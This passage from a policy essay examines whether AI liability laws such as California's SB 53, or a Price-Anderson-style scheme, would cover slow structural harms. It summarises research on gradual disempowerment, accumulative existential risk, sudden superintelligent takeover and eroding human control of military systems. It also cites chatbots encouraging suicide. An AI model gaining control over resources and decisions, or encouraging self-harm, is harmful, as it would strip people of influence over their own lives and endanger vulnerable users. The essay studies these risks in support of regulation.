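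National statistics probably couldn't settle the question either. The World Health Organization estimates that about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, a group of 800 million people would have about 72,000 suicides a year. If a chatbot caused 80 more, which is above California's threshold, the total would rise by only about 0.1 per cent, too little to notice among ordinary yearly changes.

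Without the words "single incident", SB 53 would still not clearly cover such deaths, because a chatbot that encourages suicide may not have committed any of the listed crimes. The list of acts is therefore as large an obstacle as the single-incident requirement.

### Reasons to keep the event

A law that applies only to events has a clear scope. A developer can test whether its model helps people make a weapon that might kill more than 50 people, but it has no comparable test for whether the model will weaken trust in the courts over ten years. If a statute required both assessments, the developer might spend time speculating about the courts and have less time to test for the weapon risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, makes a similar choice. Its list of risks isn't designed to cover structural risks, which arise when AI changes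 the systems and incentives around it.

The cause of a single event is also easier to prove than the cause of a gradual harm. After a cyberattack, investigators can look for the model's records and trace what it did. To fine a developer for its share of public dependence on AI, a regulator would have to separate that developer's influence from that of its competitors, social media and other changes over the same years.

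Other laws may also deal with diffuse harm. The families who sued Character.AI relied on negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability, none of which requires a minimum number of victims. In October 2025, as the lawsuits and regulatory attention grew, Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. A year later it filed for bankruptcy, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Ordinary lawsuits can evidently put pressure on a company even when no single event caused the harm, although operational problems contributed to the bankruptcy and nobody has shown how much the lawsuits mattered. Bankruptcy also limits this remedy, because people whose harm appears later may find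 that the company has little money left to pay them.

The slow harms might also never happen. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, described the structural risks of agents in March 2026 as mostly theoretical. That description covers only agents, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that general-purpose AI was already affecting labour markets and the way information spreads. The study's description is also weak reassurance about slow harms, because they would probably be hard to see in their first years.

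The argument about other laws is strongest for someone with a specific injury and a specific company to sue. It is much weaker for structural harm, because a court may have nobody to hold liable. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that calling a problem "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

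### Harm that builds up

The structural argument goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, where Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse because both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They compared this to explaining an avalanche by what triggered it, without asking why the slope was so steep.

One example of an accident is the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Early commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the system had detected the victim in time for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. The crash was one event with one death, but the competitive pressure that led to it had built up inside the company beforehand. A threshold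 based on the crash would not count that pressure, although an investigation could still reveal it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also describe harm that involves no accident. If AI made nuclear submarines easier to find, a government might strike first in a crisis because it feared losing its weapons. Every AI system would have worked as intended, and the war might not involve AI directly.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies similar reasoning to the collapse of civilisation. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it can't recover from a further shock. The philosopher Toby Ord defined catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Kasirzadeh thinks such a definition leaves out a real danger,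 and critics of SB 53 make a similar objection to the phrase "single incident".

Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments no longer have the trust or capacity to respond together.

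This scenario includes an event that would exceed any threshold. A developer that took SB 53 seriously might already assess its model's ability to attack a grid, so the law could help prevent that final step. But the damage from an attack depends on what came before it. Suppose a blackout would kill 40 people today, when hospitals have fuel and people believe official warnings, but 4,000 after years of decline. A developer that estimates the damage under today's conditions could conclude that the attack is below the threshold. The gradual decline would never count as an incident, even though it would make the blackout 100 times deadlier.

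Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody can track so many interacting effects. She replies that modelling the complexity is an advantage, because regulators in different sectors could share data and look for warning signs, as financial regulators do. This is a reasonable research programme but not yet a legal rule. She leaves others to determine the value of the critical thresholds.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence that doesn't require a sudden event at the end. In its account, institutions serve people now both because voters and consumers steer them and because they depend on human work. Companies need employees, and states need taxes on wages. If AI does the work more cheaply, the paper argues, companies that keep people in charge will lose to those that don't, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits will have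 less reason to listen to citizens.

The scenario might not cross a threshold measured in deaths or damage. In the milder version, the economy grows quickly and people may even become richer, while AI systems make more of the decisions about how to use resources. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford basic needs. By then there would be casualties, but no particular model would have caused them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes the same point about gradual loss of control, which it attributes to the interaction of many AI systems, with no "single defining event".

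People might notice and stop this, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies which profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on influencing voters and officials. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds that argument too deterministic. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. Historically, people have organised against new technologies, fought over them and changed how they were used. He expects major social conflict before or during the spread of advanced AI, some of it caused by people's expectations of what the technology will do.

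Jedlička's criticism is a reason to think a smooth, unopposed decline is less likely. The outcome could still be bad, because a conflict can be destructive or the wrong side can win. A conflict could also produce the kind of dated event that slow-onset harm usually lacks, such as a week of riots. SB 53 still wouldn't count the riot damage unless a model had contributed to it through one of the acts the law lists.

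To oppose a loss, people also have to notice it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems could decline so subtly that no one detects it until people have already given up their authority. According to the paper, long-term studies might detect such a decline earlier, but researchers still lack a formal framework that defines it.

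*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. According to the paper, this could happen through gradual institutional change without a large catastrophe, but dependence on AI would not necessarily lead to it. The paper represents human influence as a number from 0 to 1. This scale is conceptual and doesn't specify how to compare a country where everyone has a little influence with one where a few people have a lot, so an official could not use it to decide whether a law applied.

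### Copying the nuclear liability act

Several writers have proposed a version of the Price-Anderson Act for AI. The most developed proposal, Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), would make developers of the most capable models liable for harm from "Critical AI Occurrences", defined as events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Liability would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless, and exclusive, so only the developer would be liable. It would also be capped, and developers would have to buy insurance to cover it.

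A company that can't pay for a catastrophe has too little incentive to prevent one, and compulsory insurance would partly correct this. Trout adds that the most successful companies may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay for that danger in advance. He expects insurers to inspect developers and press them to take precautions, as nuclear insurers do with power plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) agrees that nuclear insurers have priced their risk successfully, but notes that policy limits protect them from the largest losses.

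This proposal assumes an event, but not necessarily a sudden or deadly one. Because it includes near misses, an escaped model that injured nobody might qualify. Under it, Hugging Face could have claimed its repair costs from OpenAI after the July 2026 hack without proving negligence, if somebody had decided that the hack could easily have been catastrophic. A finding of an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, by contrast, requires substantial damage outside the plant.

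Trout suggests the criteria might include sums of money, particular technical failures, types of threat and the people or objects affected. All 80 deaths from the prescription checker could count as one occurrence if "technical failure" meant the fault itself, but as 80 occurrences, none of them catastrophic, if it meant each wrong answer. He doesn't say which meaning applies or which body would decide. The NRC took over a year to settle those two questions at Three Mile Island.

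His proposal would do little for slow-onset harm. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they still have to prove cause. Exclusive liability also requires one responsible developer, whereas growing dependence on AI would come from many companies' products. Insurers' inspections wouldn't fill this gap, because insurers have no financial reason to look for harm that their policies don't cover.

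Critics say that nuclear catastrophes are discrete events and AI harms are not. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) replies that this criticism concerns nuclear weapons, whereas its model is civilian nuclear power. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because the NRC struggled to apply its own criteria to a civilian accident that released little radiation over six weeks. A better answer is that the Price-Anderson Act has two categories. The "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" is designed for large releases, but the broader "nuclear incident" can last for decades, as at Coldwater Creek. An AI law that copied only the broader category would cover slow harms, though victims would still have to prove what caused the harm.

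Insurers would probably resist such an open definition because of their experience with asbestos. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident" and how much cover incidents of different severity should have. It lists the three layers of cover under the Paris Convention as at least €700 million, €500 million and €300 million, or €1.5 billion in total. If AI cover had similar limits, a single fraud on a million people could use up most of the money, but none of a million separate frauds would come near the limit.

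### How far the older cases apply

Coldwater Creek is a good analogy for the lawsuits against chatbot companies. Both involve a known source and a possible link to serious harm that many of the people affected might have suffered anyway. But chatbots leave better evidence in individual cases, because a family can read the messages a chatbot sent in the hours before a death, while a tumour carries no record of its cause. Those messages may persuade a jury even if chatbots' overall effect is too small to appear in national statistics.

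The analogy is weaker for dependence and damaged institutions. Researchers could compare people who grew up beside the creek with people who lived more than 20 kilometres away. With AI, someone who never opens a chatbot still lives among employers, newspapers and officials who use one, so there may soon be no unexposed group to compare against. The source of exposure also keeps changing, because companies replace their models much faster than cancers develop.

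Flint most resembles the faulty prescription checker. Officials changed the water supply on a known date, and the same error reached thousands of homes through shared pipes, much as a bad update reaches every user of a model. Flint's request also failed because its cause was not on a list of permitted causes, and SB 53 would exclude the deaths from the prescription checker for the same reason. But a developer can withdraw a bad update within hours, whereas Flint's pipes stayed corroded after the city switched its water back. Outsiders could also test Flint's water, but only OpenAI could have produced its figures on suicidal planning, because only it has the conversations.

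Heat waves resemble slow-onset AI harms mainly in how the law measures them. FEMA's indicator counts public costs, so hundreds of deaths barely affect it, and a threshold based on deaths and property damage would be just as insensitive to a loss of human influence. The causes are less alike, because a government can restrict an AI product but cannot stop a heat wave. This makes prevention more realistic for AI and inaction harder to excuse.

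Heat is also far easier to measure than dependence on AI. Meteorologists have long temperature records for most cities, and health officials can eventually count the dead. One of the few published figures on AI dependence is OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. The estimate covers only one product, and OpenAI warns that it may change materially as the company revises its definitions and methods.
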